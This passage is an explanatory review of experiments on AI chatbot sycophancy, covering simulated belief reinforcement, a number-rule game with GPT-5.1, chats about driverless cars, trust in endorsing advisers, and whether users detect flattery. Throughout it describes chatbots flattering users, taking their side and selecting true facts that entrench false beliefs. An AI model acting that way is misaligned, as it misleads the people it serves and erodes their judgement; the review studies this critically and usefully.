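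In their model, true facts can keep a false belief going. Once a user firmly holds the false view and keeps stating it, 64% of the sycophantic replies support it, compared with 40% of the impartial ones. If more than about 42% of the replies are sycophantic, most of the facts the user hears support the falsehood, and the user's confidence in it tends to keep rising. The model shows that selecting which facts to present can produce this effect on its own. It uses simulated users and simplified probabilities, so it doesn't measure how often this happens to real people.

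### A game with three numbers

Batista and Griffiths tested their account on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to guess the rule behind them. Most people think of something like "goes up by two", and when they can choose their own tests, they tend to try sequences that fit their guess, such as 8-10-12. In this version the rule was that all three numbers are even, so a test like 8-10-12 also fits the rule and doesn't show people that their guess is wrong.

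Participants played three rounds with GPT-5.1. The first round always began with the sequence 2-4-6, and the chatbot supplied a new sequence for each of the other two. In every round, participants stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for each of the five groups.

| Group | The chatbot's instructions | Found the rule | Change in confidence, first to last round |
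|---|---|---|---|
| Random sequence | Show even numbers from a fixed random list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Rule disconfirming | Show even numbers that break the participant's guess, such as 2-8-14 | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable | Validate the participant enthusiastically; no instructions on sequences | 11.8% | Below +9.5 |
| Rule confirming | Show even numbers that fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
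| Default | Run the game, with no instructions on how to choose sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random even numbers found the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot. They also lost most of their confidence, which was reasonable for the 70% who still had the wrong answer. In the random group, 16.1% left without giving a final rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. This can't explain the fall in confidence, because the average drop would have been about 48 points even if those people had lost none.

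Confirming examples affected people's confidence more clearly than their chances of finding the rule. In the confirming group, 8.4% found the rule, compared with 14.1% in the disconfirming group, but that gap could be chance (p = 0.14). The difference in confidence is unlikely to be chance. Among people who never found the rule, those who saw two sequences that the chatbot had chosen to fit their wrong answer became 10.5 points more confident in it, while those who saw disconfirming sequences became 15.8 points less confident.

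Random sequences may have worked better than disconfirming ones because they ruled out more guesses. The sequence 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by two" but not "even numbers going up", which the researchers counted as wrong. A random list could include a sequence that goes down, which would rule out both. An assistant that argues with whatever the user last said may therefore be less useful than one that offers a fair sample of the evidence.

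#### Was there any flattery?

Only the agreeable chatbot had instructions to flatter. Its prompt, modelled on the one Rathje and colleagues used, told it to make people feel intelligent and correct. The confirming chatbot's instructions covered only which numbers to choose, yet its users gained the most confidence of any group, so the effect did not require deliberate flattery.

Adding flattery to the default chatbot did not make people less likely to find the rule either. The agreeable group found it slightly more often than the default group (11.8% against 5.9%), but with roughly 100 people in each group, the gap could easily be chance. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tone, because each chatbot chose its own sequences and their choices may have differed. GPT-5.1 may also have complimented people in every group without being asked, and the researchers did not remove or measure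 these compliments.

Batista and Griffiths describe the default chatbot as equivalent to the confirming one, based on an equivalence test with bounds of plus or minus 11.3 points of confidence. Those bounds are generous, since confidence rose by only 9.5 points in one group and 5.4 in the other. Even a chatbot with no effect would have fallen within 11.3 points of the confirming one. A safer conclusion is that the default chatbot also raised confidence and that its users rarely found the rule.

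The number game differs from a political argument in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. People have no stake in a rule about even numbers, so they drop a guess about it more easily than a view on abortion. But the chatbot was the players' only source of new examples, whereas someone who discusses immigration with a chatbot has also heard about it from newspapers, relatives and opponents. That may be why ordinary GPT-4o did not make people's political views detectably more extreme, while ordinary GPT-5.1 did raise confidence in the number game.

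### Allowing for the slant

The mother with the five studies went wrong because she assumed they were a fair sample. If she had known that the assistant was choosing studies to please her, she could have discounted them. Chandra and colleagues included simulated users who knew how a sycophantic chatbot works. These users were unsure at first how often their own chatbot pandered, and they revised their estimate as the conversation went on.

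Far fewer users who were on the alert for sycophancy ended up sure of something false, but it still misled some of them. When the chatbot could invent facts, moderate levels of sycophancy were the most dangerous. If it pandered in more than about 60% of its replies, users noticed that it always agreed with them and stopped relying on it. If it pandered less often, it was right often enough to keep their trust. A chatbot that used only true facts misled more of these users than one that made facts up, probably because selected true facts leave fewer signs of bias.

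Real people may not be on guard against one-sided chatbots, since participants in the political experiments tended to see the validating ones as unbiased. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found behaviour that looks more like people discounting the chatbot's arguments. Its 1,500 participants said which way they were leaning before making each of ten decisions, on matters such as investing or sharing money. The chatbot's arguments favoured that leaning, but people who leaned in opposite directions still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they chatted than if they didn't. A chatbot told to be more sycophantic drew them together less, but did not drive them significantly further apart than having no chat.

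The proposed explanation is that people expect an assistant to favour their side and allow for the usual amount of slant. They then learn something from the facts that remain, and a chatbot shifts them towards their own side only when it is more slanted than they are used to. This fits the finding that opinions converged more among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less, since frequent users have had more practice making that allowance. Opinions also converged more when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more facts.

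This is compatible with the political experiments, where the ordinary chatbot had no detectable effect on extremity and only the one instructed to validate made views more extreme. The topics may explain the rest of the difference. Many participants had probably never thought about the investment problem before, so even a slanted chatbot could tell them something useful about the other side. On abortion, most people already know the other side's main arguments, so a chatbot that supplies only their own gives them little except more reasons to keep their view. Sun and Wang asked people about self-driving cars and found that opinions hardly changed during the chat.

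## How do praise and agreement combine to affect trust in the assistant?

The conversations about self-driving cars barely changed people's opinions of the cars, but they did change opinions of the chatbot. Sun and Wang found that a plain-spoken chatbot seemed more genuine when it shifted to the user's view, while a gushing one seemed less genuine when it did. The pattern was similar in Study 2a, in which 804 people read replies to other people's quarrels. They trusted the assistant more when it sided with the user, but mostly when its tone was plain. Both results are statistically fragile.

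### Four chatbots on driverless cars

Sun and Wang chose driverless cars as the topic because opinion was almost evenly split. In a pretest with 101 people, 45% were in favour and 40% against, whereas opinions on climate change, social media and AI in healthcare were lopsided. They recruited 250 Americans, excluded 26, and had each of the remaining 224 chat with one of four versions of GPT-4o for about six minutes. All four versions used the same background articles, opened with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion.

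After that, the adaptive versions took the participant's side. They were prompted to "emphasize benefits only and downplay concerns" with supporters of the technology, and to discuss only its limits and risks with sceptics. The balanced versions kept presenting both sides. One adaptive and one balanced version had a complimentary demeanour, with a warm tone and plenty of praise. The other two had a neutral demeanour, with a concise, professional style and no emotion or praise.

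| | Adaptive | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | "That's such a brilliant perspective!", then research that backs the user | "I love how you're thinking about the human element!", then a case for combining human judgement with AI |
| Neutral | "Available data supports your observation", then favourable safety results | Safety figures and risks, which support "neither complete rejection nor unconditional acceptance" |

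### Resistance, company and sincerity

People who feel pushed often get annoyed and look for holes in what they hear, a reaction psychologists call reactance. On a seven-point scale, reactance averaged 2.75 with the balanced chatbots and 2.09 with the adaptive ones, so hearing the other side irritated people slightly. Compliments had no significant effect on reactance (p = 0.115).

Compliments increased the sense of dealing with a person (social presence), which averaged 4.10 with the complimentary chatbots and 3.56 with the neutral ones.

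The most interesting result is for authenticity, which Sun and Wang measured by asking participants to rate how artificial or insincere the chatbot seemed, and how much it seemed to be "pretending something just to please its users". They reversed the scores so that a higher number means more authentic.

| Perceived authenticity | Balanced | Adaptive | Effect of adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 | +0.38 |
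| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 | −0.48 |
| Effect of compliments | +0.32 | −0.54 | Interaction: −0.86 |

Averaged over the two tones, the chatbot adapting its stance to the user's made almost no difference to how authentic it seemed (p = 0.81). An experiment that varied only stance would therefore have found no effect on authenticity. But the interaction between stance and tone is statistically significant (p = 0.033), which suggests that the effect of agreement on perceived authenticity depends on tone.

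The data do not firmly establish either half of the pattern. Sun and Wang describe the fall in authenticity when the complimentary chatbot adapted as significant, but each group average has a standard error of about 0.2, so the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.28. The fall of 0.48 is therefore only 1.7 standard errors from zero and the rise of 0.38 only 1.3, while significance requires about 1.96. The effect of compliments on the adaptive chatbot comes closest, at 1.9.

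The interaction is 0.60 standard deviations, less than an experiment of this size can reliably detect, so the true effect is probably smaller. The paper reports the interaction for authenticity but not for reactance or social presence. If the researchers tested all three, a simple correction for multiple tests would raise the p-value from 0.033 to about 0.10.

### Did the flattering chatbot lose trust?

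Sun and Wang conclude that complimentary chatbots lose trust when they adapt their stance to the user's, while neutral ones gain it. They measured cognitive trust (whether the chatbot seemed reliable and expert, much like performance trust), affective trust (a feeling of care and emotional connection) and the intention to keep using the chatbot. But they do not report how much people trusted each of the four chatbots. Their conclusion rests on a mediation analysis, which multiplies the effect of stance and tone on authenticity by the link between authenticity and trust.

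In this analysis, compliments changed the part of adapting's effect that runs through authenticity by −0.16 points for cognitive trust, −0.14 for affective trust and −0.12 for intention to use. All three confidence intervals exclude zero, though the one for cognitive trust does so only narrowly (−0.37 to −0.01).

Agreement can also affect trust by provoking less reactance. The same paper estimates that adapting raised cognitive trust by 0.25 points and intention to use by 0.15 in this way. The text also reports this benefit for affective trust, but the estimate is −0.01, with an interval that includes zero.

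As a rough estimate, if the 0.16 divides in the same proportions as the effects on authenticity, adapting lowered cognitive trust in the complimentary chatbot by about 0.09 points and raised it in the neutral one by about 0.07. Trust in the complimentary chatbot would still rise overall, because adapting also added 0.25 by provoking less resistance. The true sum could differ, since the estimates come from separate models and people who find a chatbot irritating probably also find it insincere. Still, the published figures don't rule out that people trusted the flattering chatbot more than the equally complimentary one that gave both sides, even though they found it less sincere.

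The analysis also treats authenticity as a cause of trust, but participants rated both in the same questionnaire, so trust could instead affect the authenticity ratings. Someone who already trusts a chatbot for another reason may well call it authentic.

### What participants wrote

The written comments fit the authenticity ratings. Of the roughly 56 people who used the adaptive, complimentary chatbot, 26 expressed scepticism. One called it "VERY disingenuous" and compared it to a "yes man". A man whose neutral chatbot had agreed with him doubted that its programming was the reason, writing, "I think I was making good points". A woman who used the balanced, complimentary version liked that it "validated my side, but also offered different viewpoints". Sun and Wang caution that such comments illustrate themes and do not measure differences between the groups.

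Ten people complained that the overly agreeable chatbot had little substance. One said that it agreed with everything but "didn't really add much information" for or against her arguments. If compliments took up space that the neutral chatbot used for evidence, the agreeable chatbot may have seemed less authentic partly because it gave less evidence for its arguments.

Another comment suggests that the adaptive chatbot did not always follow its instructions. A 69-year-old man praised it for valid points that "pleasantly countered my statements", although its prompt told it to support him. The chatbot also departs from its instructions in the published sample chat, where it congratulates a sceptic on a point about safety but then mentions that driverless cars have done well in testing and never get tired or drunk. The stances therefore probably differed less in practice than in their prompts.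 People rated how much the chatbot's opinions had shifted towards their own at 4.58 for the adaptive versions and 4.01 for the balanced ones.

### What else changed with stance and tone

The adaptive chatbots agreed with the user and also left out evidence against the user's view. This omission matters most for the neutral version, which agreed largely by citing data. "Available data supports your observation" sounds like a research finding that favours the user. People may have found that chatbot authentic because they took its selection of facts for a fair summary. A chatbot that said "I agree" in the same neutral tone, without any data, might have seemed less authentic.

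These assistants also changed position during the chat, from a balanced overview to the user's side. This shift may have made the complimentary version seem especially insincere, because it began praising users' views at about the time it adopted them. An assistant that took the user's side from its first reply would not show this sign of insincerity.

The chatbots also differed in formality, but informality alone can't explain the pattern. Some people may find it artificial when a machine opens with "Oh, I totally get why you feel that way!", whatever it goes on to say, yet the balanced chatbot used the same chatty style and seemed, if anything, more authentic for it. Informality combined with constant agreement might explain the pattern.

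The chatbots' stances were also not fully separate from their tones. In its sample chat, the balanced, complimentary chatbot partly endorses a sceptic's view, saying "You're absolutely right that human judgment is incredibly valuable", then gives a different view by explaining how AI could assist. An early draft of the paper quotes the prompt for the adaptive, less friendly chatbot as an instruction to "align with and compliment the user's inputs". If the prompt did say "compliment", the neutral condition was not free of praise, but the word may be a slip for "complement", and that chatbot's sample chat contains no gushing.

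#### Numbers that conflict

Some of the published statistics contradict one another. Ratings of how complimentary the two kinds of chatbot seemed differed by only 0.16, with standard errors of 0.11. An F value is the squared ratio of a difference to its standard error in a comparison like this, so it should be about

0.16² ÷ (0.11² + 0.11²) ≈ 1.1

The paper gives 6.39. The stance check has an error in the opposite direction: its published F is 4.53, but the averages and standard errors imply about 9.6. Both manipulations may still have worked, but the figures don't reliably show how strongly people perceived them.

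The average authenticity rating across all participants is also given as 4.25, higher than the average in any of the four groups. The most likely explanation is that someone calculated the overall figure before reversing the scores, which would not affect the finding. Reversing 4.25 on a seven-point scale gives 3.75, close to the average of the four groups. If the group averages were instead the unreversed ones, the true finding would be the opposite of the one reported. The written comments make that unlikely, but only the raw data could rule it out.

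#### Did cool agreement entrench opinions?

Sun and Wang also looked at whether the chatbots reinforced people's existing views on driverless cars. Average opinion did not change significantly (p = 0.397), but the average could also stay the same if supporters became more favorable and opponents became equally less favorable. They therefore calculated how many people with an initial leaning kept or strengthened it.

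| Chatbot | Kept or strengthened their view | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, neutral | 72.9% | 0.40 |
| Adaptive, complimentary | 67.9% | 0.34 |
| Balanced, complimentary | 60.4% | 0.45 |
| Balanced, neutral | 57.1% | 0.45 |

The paper suggests that the neutral, adaptive chatbot reinforced people's beliefs most because it seemed the most authentic. But this comes from an exploratory analysis without a significance test, which counted people whose opinion did not change as reinforced. The five-point gap between the two adaptive chatbots could easily be due to chance, since the standard error for groups of this size is about nine points. The average change was also slightly larger with the balanced chatbots, which does not fit the paper's explanation. Agreement may have helped people hold on to their views, but there is no good evidence that a neutral tone made it more effective.

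### Trust in the adviser who takes your side

Study 2a is larger and reports ratings of the assistant directly. The friendly style hardly changed how participants judged their own conduct. Cheng and colleagues also asked participants to rate the reply's quality and how likely they were to use the assistant again for similar questions. Participants rated performance trust, which covered whether the assistant seemed dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous, and moral trust, which covered whether it seemed moral, truthful, considerate and genuine, and whether it had integrity and goodwill.

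Endorsement raised the likelihood of returning by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale when the tone was plain and by 0.26 when it was friendly (0.83 plus the interaction of −0.57). For moral trust, the effect of endorsement was 0.61 with a plain tone and −0.02 with a friendly one (0.61 plus the interaction of −0.63). The table gives all four outcomes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The figures for endorsement in a friendly tone and for friendliness in an endorsing reply are derived from the published coefficients and intervals.

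| Outcome | Endorsement, plain tone | Endorsement, friendly tone | Friendliness, critical reply | Friendliness, endorsing reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.26 (−0.14 to 0.66) | +0.23 (−0.17 to 0.63) | −0.34 (−0.75 to 0.07) |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.22 (−0.12 to 0.56) | +0.26 (−0.07 to 0.59) | −0.16 (−0.50 to 0.18) |
| Performance trust | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.09 (−0.23 to 0.41) | +0.16 (−0.16 to 0.48) | −0.22 (−0.54 to 0.10) |
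| Moral trust | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | −0.02 (−0.39 to 0.35) | +0.41 (0.04 to 0.78) | −0.22 (−0.60 to 0.16) |

The plain endorsing reply scored highest on every measure. Moral trust, for example, averaged about 5.0 after that reply, 4.8 after either friendly reply and 4.4 after plain criticism, on a scale from 0 to 7. People trusted the plain assistant more when it took their side, but they found the friendly assistant about as honest and well-meaning whether it agreed with them or criticized them.

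Friendliness raised all four ratings of the critical assistant and lowered all four ratings of the endorsing one. This consistency is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because the same people gave all four ratings and someone who likes a reply tends to score it highly on everything. Individually, only the critical assistant's gain in moral trust is distinguishable from zero. The intervals for the endorsing assistant also include small gains from friendliness.

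The pattern hardly changes when Cheng and colleagues adjust for participants' personality, background and attitude to AI. When the assistant's tone is friendly, the adjusted advantage of endorsement is about 0.22 for returning to the assistant and almost exactly zero for moral trust.

### Which of the interactions hold up?

In the preprint, the interactions for returning and moral trust are significant at the 5% level, but those for quality and performance trust are not. Testing six outcomes makes a false positive more likely, so the version in *Science* applies a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among significant results. Cheng and colleagues report that only the interaction for moral trust remained significant after this correction.

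However, the journal version gives the interaction coefficient for moral trust as −0.57, with an interval from −1.14 to zero. In the preprint, those numbers are for the likelihood of returning, and the coefficient for moral trust is −0.63, with an interval from −1.16 to −0.10. The preprint's average effects suggest that −0.63 is correct. Averaged over both tones, endorsement raised moral trust by 0.29 points. That average should equal the plain-tone effect plus half the interaction, which is 0.295 with −0.63 and 0.325 with −0.57. The journal's figure is probably a copying error, and checking its supplementary regression table could confirm this.

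A bigger problem is that the −0.63 interaction does not seem to remain significant after the correction either. Its interval implies a p-value of about 0.02. Correcting for the interactions across all six outcomes would raise that to about 0.12, and correcting for only the four ratings of the assistant would raise it to about 0.08. Cheng and colleagues may have grouped the tests or calculated the standard errors differently. Until that is clear, it is safer to treat the interaction as suggestive.

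### How far the two experiments agree

Both experiments suggest that a warm manner does more for trust in an assistant that disagrees with the user than in one that agrees. Their most comparable measures are authenticity and moral trust, since both concern the assistant's sincerity. The interaction between warmth and agreement is −0.60 standard deviations in the driverless-car chats and about −0.33 in study 2a. Weighting each by its precision gives a combined estimate of −0.38, with an interval from about −0.63 to −0.14. The combined estimate is stronger evidence than either experiment alone, but the choice of outcomes is somewhat favorable, because each team reported a significant interaction on them.

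The studies are less consistent on whether warm agreement reduces trust. In the driverless-car chats, the complimentary chatbot seemed less sincere when it adapted to the user's view than when it gave both sides. In study 2a, endorsing the user did not reduce trust in a friendly assistant, but it raised it little. The results may differ because the chatbots that did not adapt were balanced, while the assistant that did not endorse users told them they were in the wrong, and a balanced adviser is easier to like. Either way, the claim that people distrust a warm assistant for agreeing rests on a difference that could be due to chance.

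Neither experiment isolates the effect of praise. In study 2a, both the plain and the friendly endorsing replies contained praise, and in the driverless-car chats it was combined with warmth and informality. The common finding is therefore about flattering tone as a whole, and compliments might matter more or less than the rest of it.

The wording of the replies in study 2a may also have contributed. The friendly critical reply about the pregnancy announcement opens with "I think it's important to be honest with you", while the friendly endorsing reply has no similar statement. Participants then rated whether the assistant was truthful and genuine, and they could reasonably see an assistant as both if it says it is being honest and then tells the user something unwelcome. The friendly critical reply was also gentler in its judgement than the plain one, so some of the extra moral trust may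 be due to the softer criticism.

The live chats in study 3 suggest a limit to the pattern. Both assistants had instructions to be polite, respectful and empathic, yet endorsement still raised moral trust by 0.45 points, so ordinary courtesy evidently does not cancel the trust gained by taking someone's side. Canceling it may require a close friend's tone or repeated compliments, or the canceling effect may be weaker when people discuss their own quarrels.

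### Why cool agreement could be more credible

One explanation is that people use an assistant's tone to guess its motives. Suppose a woman thinks that a plain-spoken assistant would agree with 80% of good arguments and 40% of bad ones. When it agrees with her, the odds that her argument is good should double. If an assistant calls her brilliant, she may decide that it is trying to please her and would agree with 95% of good arguments and 90% of bad ones. Its agreement should then raise the odds by only about 6%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a compliment could make an assistant's agreement weaker evidence that an argument is good.

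The same reasoning would explain why warmth helps a critical assistant. Criticism is rarely a way to please someone, so a friendly manner suggests that the assistant means well and is unlikely to be ingratiation. Moral trust partly measures whether the assistant seems to mean well.

In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Sun argues that people often recognise excessive flattery but find it much harder to detect an assistant that adjusts its opinions in a neutral tone. This is plausible, but the published results do not test it directly. They include only an average across both tones for how much people noticed the change of stance, so they do not show whether compliments made the change more obvious.

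People may also expect a machine to be objective and take an impersonal style as a sign that it is. Study 2b, with 801 participants, provides some related evidence. Cheng and colleagues reused the plain replies from study 2a and told people that they came from either an AI or another person. Endorsement made people feel more in the right and less willing to make amends, and both effects were larger among those who saw the adviser as objective. But participants rated the adviser's objectivity after reading the reply, so they may have rated it as more objective because they accepted its verdict. The experiment also did not vary tone, so it does not show that a plain style makes an assistant seem more objective.

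### Less trust does not mean less influence

Even if gushing makes people suspicious of an assistant, Study 2b gives reason to doubt that this protects them. Participants trusted the same reply less when they believed an AI rather than a person had written it, but it swayed them about as much. Moral trust was 1.09 points lower for the AI and performance trust 0.56 points lower, and participants were less inclined to return for further advice. The supposed source made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, and it did not significantly change the effect of endorsement on either.

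Study 2a shows a similar gap between trust and influence. When the assistant's tone was friendly, endorsement did not increase moral trust in it but still made people feel about two points more in the right. People can find a flatterer slightly insincere and still believe the flattery. These experiments also measured trust after only a single reply, and trust may matter more over months, when it affects whom people go back to for advice.

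Removing the friendliness from a sycophantic assistant is therefore an unattractive remedy. Study 2a's estimates suggest that readers would feel just as sure they were right, and their likelihood of returning would rise from about 4.7 to 5.0. The rise could be due to chance, but there is no sign that a plainer style would make people more wary.

Making an honest assistant friendlier looks more promising. Cheng and colleagues worry that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy because it keeps people coming back. In study 2a, people said they were less likely to return to a critical assistant, which told them they were wrong, than to an endorsing one. The gap was 0.83 points when both assistants were plain and 0.26 points when both were friendly. Friendliness therefore reduced the gap by about two-thirds, although the interval around that estimate runs from almost no reduction to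 a complete one.

Sun and Wang make a compatible recommendation that complimentary assistants should hold a consistent position and give balanced information even when it contradicts the user. A developer who tried this would need to check that the assistant stayed honest, since training a model to sound warmer can also make it more agreeable. In the University of Florida article, the same researchers also propose that assistants should signal when they adapt their answers to the user's views, and that users should be able to adjust how much the assistant adapts. An adjustable setting would protect only the people who turned agreement down, and more than half of the participants in the choice experiment by Ibrahim's team preferred the affirming assistant.

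## Can users tell when an assistant is flattering them?

Flattery is easier to resist when people recognise it. If the man who cancelled on his sister notices that an assistant praises everything he types, he can ignore its remark about his self-awareness. But he has no reason to correct for the reply leaving his sister out if he doesn't notice the omission. Users may therefore discount the parts of a sycophantic reply that they detect and still be influenced by the rest. People seem to spot gushing praise fairly easily. They can also see when an assistant agrees with them, but they often mistake the agreement for fairness.

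### What outside readers notice

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* is the most careful measure of what people notice. The researchers drew nine candidate dimensions of sycophancy from dictionary definitions and earlier papers, including hedging, inauthenticity and deference to authority. They wrote 30 statements covering them, with some help from ChatGPT, and tested the statements on three samples of about 290 people. Each participant read one conversation between a person and a chatbot, then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on each statement.

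People in the first sample read conversations about stress in which the chatbots hardly ever disagreed, so the statements about disagreement weren't useful. The researchers kept the eight statements that worked best and brought back eight others that seemed important in theory. They gave these 16 to a second sample, along with new conversations in which the chatbot was instructed either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user. A factor analysis, which identifies statements that people tend to rate alike, left eight in three groups. In a third sample with different conversations, three groups again fitted the ratings significantly better than one.

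The table gives the average ratings from the second sample. The last two columns give the gap between the chatbots in standard deviations (d). The gaps for the third sample are calculated from the published averages.

| Facet | Statements about the chatbot | Sycophantic | Challenging | d, second sample | d, third sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supported A's viewpoint; did not disagree; did not question A's assumptions | 4.46 | 2.70 | 2.17 | 1.36 |
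| Obsequiousness | Flattered excessively; seemed eager to please; tried to get in A's good graces | 3.82 | 2.17 | 1.85 | 1.26 |
| Excitement | Was enthusiastic; seemed excited to engage with A | 3.93 | 3.51 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

A d of 2.17 means that if you picked one reader of each chatbot at random, the reader of the sycophantic one would give the higher rating for agreement about 94% of the time. The figure for excitement is only about 63% because even the challenging chatbot seemed enthusiastic, which makes enthusiasm a poor sign of sycophancy.

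Readers who found the chatbot more obsequious trusted it less, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in the second and third samples. Uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust (−0.01 and 0.02). These are only correlations, but they fit the idea that people treat compliments as a warning sign and agreement as normal.

The large gaps probably overstate what ordinary users would notice, because one chatbot had instructions to flatter and the other to argue, and few commercial assistants differ that much. The gap for uncritical agreement was also smaller in personal conversations (1.53 points) than in conversations about moral questions (1.97 points), because the challenging chatbot seemed more agreeable when the subject was personal.

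The participants were also reading someone else's conversation. The researchers point out that people may be less likely to notice sycophancy when they receive it themselves, because people who think they are making sense will see agreement as appropriate.

### Three facets as three manipulation checks

Sun and Wang's single manipulation check could not show whether people had noticed the warmth, the praise or the agreement. Measuring the three facets separately could show which of them people noticed, if people perceive them as different things.

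People who found a chatbot more uncritically agreeable than other readers did were only slightly more likely to find it obsequious. Among people who read the same kind of chatbot, the two ratings correlated at only about 0.22 in the second sample and 0.27 in the third. These are estimates from the published averages and standard deviations, and they assume that the groups were of equal size. The correlations across the full samples were higher, at 0.61 and 0.49, because the same chatbot was instructed both to agree and to flatter, which raised both ratings together.

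The facets are distinct enough to report separately, but they don't match the parts of a reply one to one. Uncritical agreement is a reasonable measure of endorsement. Obsequiousness covers both compliments and motives, so an assistant with a cool tone that agreed with everything might seem eager to please without complimenting the user. The statement about excessive flattery, used alone, would measure praise better. None of the eight statements is about whether the chatbot was kind or caring, so an experiment on warmth would need another measure.

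It is also unclear whether the ratings move separately when only one part of the reply changes. The researchers suggest testing chatbots that are high on one facet and low on the others. The sixteen replies from study 2a would be a convenient start, since they already vary friendly style and endorsement independently.

AI models are not a good substitute for human readers here. The researchers had GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate 838 conversations on the same statements. The models' excitement ratings for the sycophantic and challenging chatbots differed by 1.9 to 2.2 points, almost as much as their ratings on the other two facets. Human readers' excitement ratings in the second sample differed by only 0.4 points. A team that relied on the models' ratings might believe it had made a chatbot much more enthusiastic when people could hardly notice the difference.

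### From critical to hyper-sycophantic

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* used degrees of sycophancy instead of two extremes. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the definitions below and had it reply at each level to people describing conflicts at work or in their personal lives. Three specialists in human–computer interaction then checked that the levels were distinguishable.

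| Level | Tone | Treatment of the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Corrective and challenging | Questions or criticises it |
| Neutral | Restrained and impersonal | Neither supports nor opposes it |
| Affirmative | Polite, supportive and mildly warm | Validates it to a limited extent |
| Sycophantic | Strongly approving, with praise | Takes the user's side and reinforces it |
| Hyper-sycophantic | Effusive, flattering and deferential | Endorses it fully and glorifies it |

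501 people rated replies about personal conflicts and 502 rated replies about work. Perceived sycophancy rose as the replies went from critical to neutral to affirmative to sycophantic, most steeply at the last step. Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical replies to the neutral or affirmative ones and then fell. By a rough calculation from the published F statistics, the reply's level of sycophancy explains about a quarter of the variation in perceived sycophancy, after allowing for differences between participants, but only about 3% of the variation in trust.

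Participants rated the critical replies least warm and the affirmative ones warmest. In most conditions, they found the hyper-sycophantic replies less warm than the affirmative ones. The warmth score averaged ratings of "warm", "friendly" and "sincere", and it may have fallen mainly because the replies seemed less sincere, which would fit Sun and Wang's result on authenticity. For conflicts in personal relationships, however, warmth rose again at the hyper-sycophantic level. People may take extravagant support for a sign of care when the subject is a quarrel with someone close to them.

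Each level changes tone and endorsement together. Between the affirmative and sycophantic levels, the reply starts to both praise the user and take the user's side, so the jump in perceived sycophancy could come from either. The questionnaire doesn't separate them, because it averages ratings of six statements into a single score. One statement is about exaggerated praise, and another is about the reply matching the participant's point of view. One underlying factor accounts for 72% of the variation in the answers, but this doesn't show that people confuse praise with agreement, since the replies always increased both at once.

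Participants may also have had an advantage that users lack. The published degrees of freedom imply that each participant rated ten replies, which would be all five levels for each of two kinds of conflict. A gushing reply is easy to recognise just after a neutral one, but someone who uses a single assistant doesn't get that comparison.

Users also mostly meet milder sycophancy than the top level. The researchers collected answers to 20 real conflicts from ten recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and had the models score them on the same six statements. Most averages were low to moderate, and the highest, from GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8, were a little above 4.3 on the seven-point scale. AI raters score differently from people, so the exact figures matter less than this general pattern.

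### Why undue agreement is harder to catch

Complaints from users suggest that they detect praise and undue agreement in different ways. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025. Users could recognise flattery from a single reply, either because it used stock words such as "Beautiful" and "Perfect" or because it called an ordinary question phenomenal.

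Users had to test the model to catch it agreeing too readily, because they couldn't tell whether its agreement was warranted without something to compare it with. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up proposed deliberately weak business ideas, and it supported them all. Others asked Claude or Gemini the same question, looked the answer up, or pretended to be a different person. Some noticed that the model reversed its answer when they reworded the question.

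A quarrel often has no answer to look up. The man who cancelled on his sister could retell the story as if he were the sister and see whether the assistant took her side too, but he would first have to suspect flattery. Noshin and colleagues studied people who had already noticed a problem and were discussing it in public, so their data cannot show how many users miss it.

In a laboratory study, *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), novices worked with an assistant to fix faulty machine-learning programs. Most said they had not noticed signs of sycophancy. Unlike people reading others' chats, they were trying to complete a task and had no reason to study the assistant's manner.

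### When agreement looks like fairness

When asked directly how biased their chatbot was, participants in the political experiments in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* viewed chatbots that validated their opinions as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased. Yet the validating chatbots were instructed to affirm whatever the participant thought. Supporters and opponents of gun control could hear opposite things from the same chatbot and both believe it was neutral.

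People probably judge a chatbot's bias by how far its views are from their own. Someone who thinks stricter gun laws obviously save lives will see a chatbot that says so as accurate. A participant can know that the chatbot agreed with them and still not realise that it would have agreed with the opposite view.

That distinction may explain why the readers in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* seem so much more perceptive. Participants in the second and third samples read conversations supplied by Steve Rathje, who led the political experiments, and clearly saw the difference in agreement and flattery. But they had not taken part in those conversations, and they rated what the chatbot did, not whether it was biased. Researchers could test which difference matters by showing the same transcripts to the original users and to strangers, and asking both groups about agreement, flattery and bias.

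In the experiments on quarrels, Cheng and colleagues report that participants frequently described the sycophantic assistant as "objective", "fair" or "honest". After reading or chatting, participants wrote a few sentences about the AI, and GPT-4o labelled whether they mentioned that it was objective, unbiased or neutral. According to the preprint, 7% of the comments on the sycophantic assistant did so, compared with 8% of those on the non-sycophantic one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.18).

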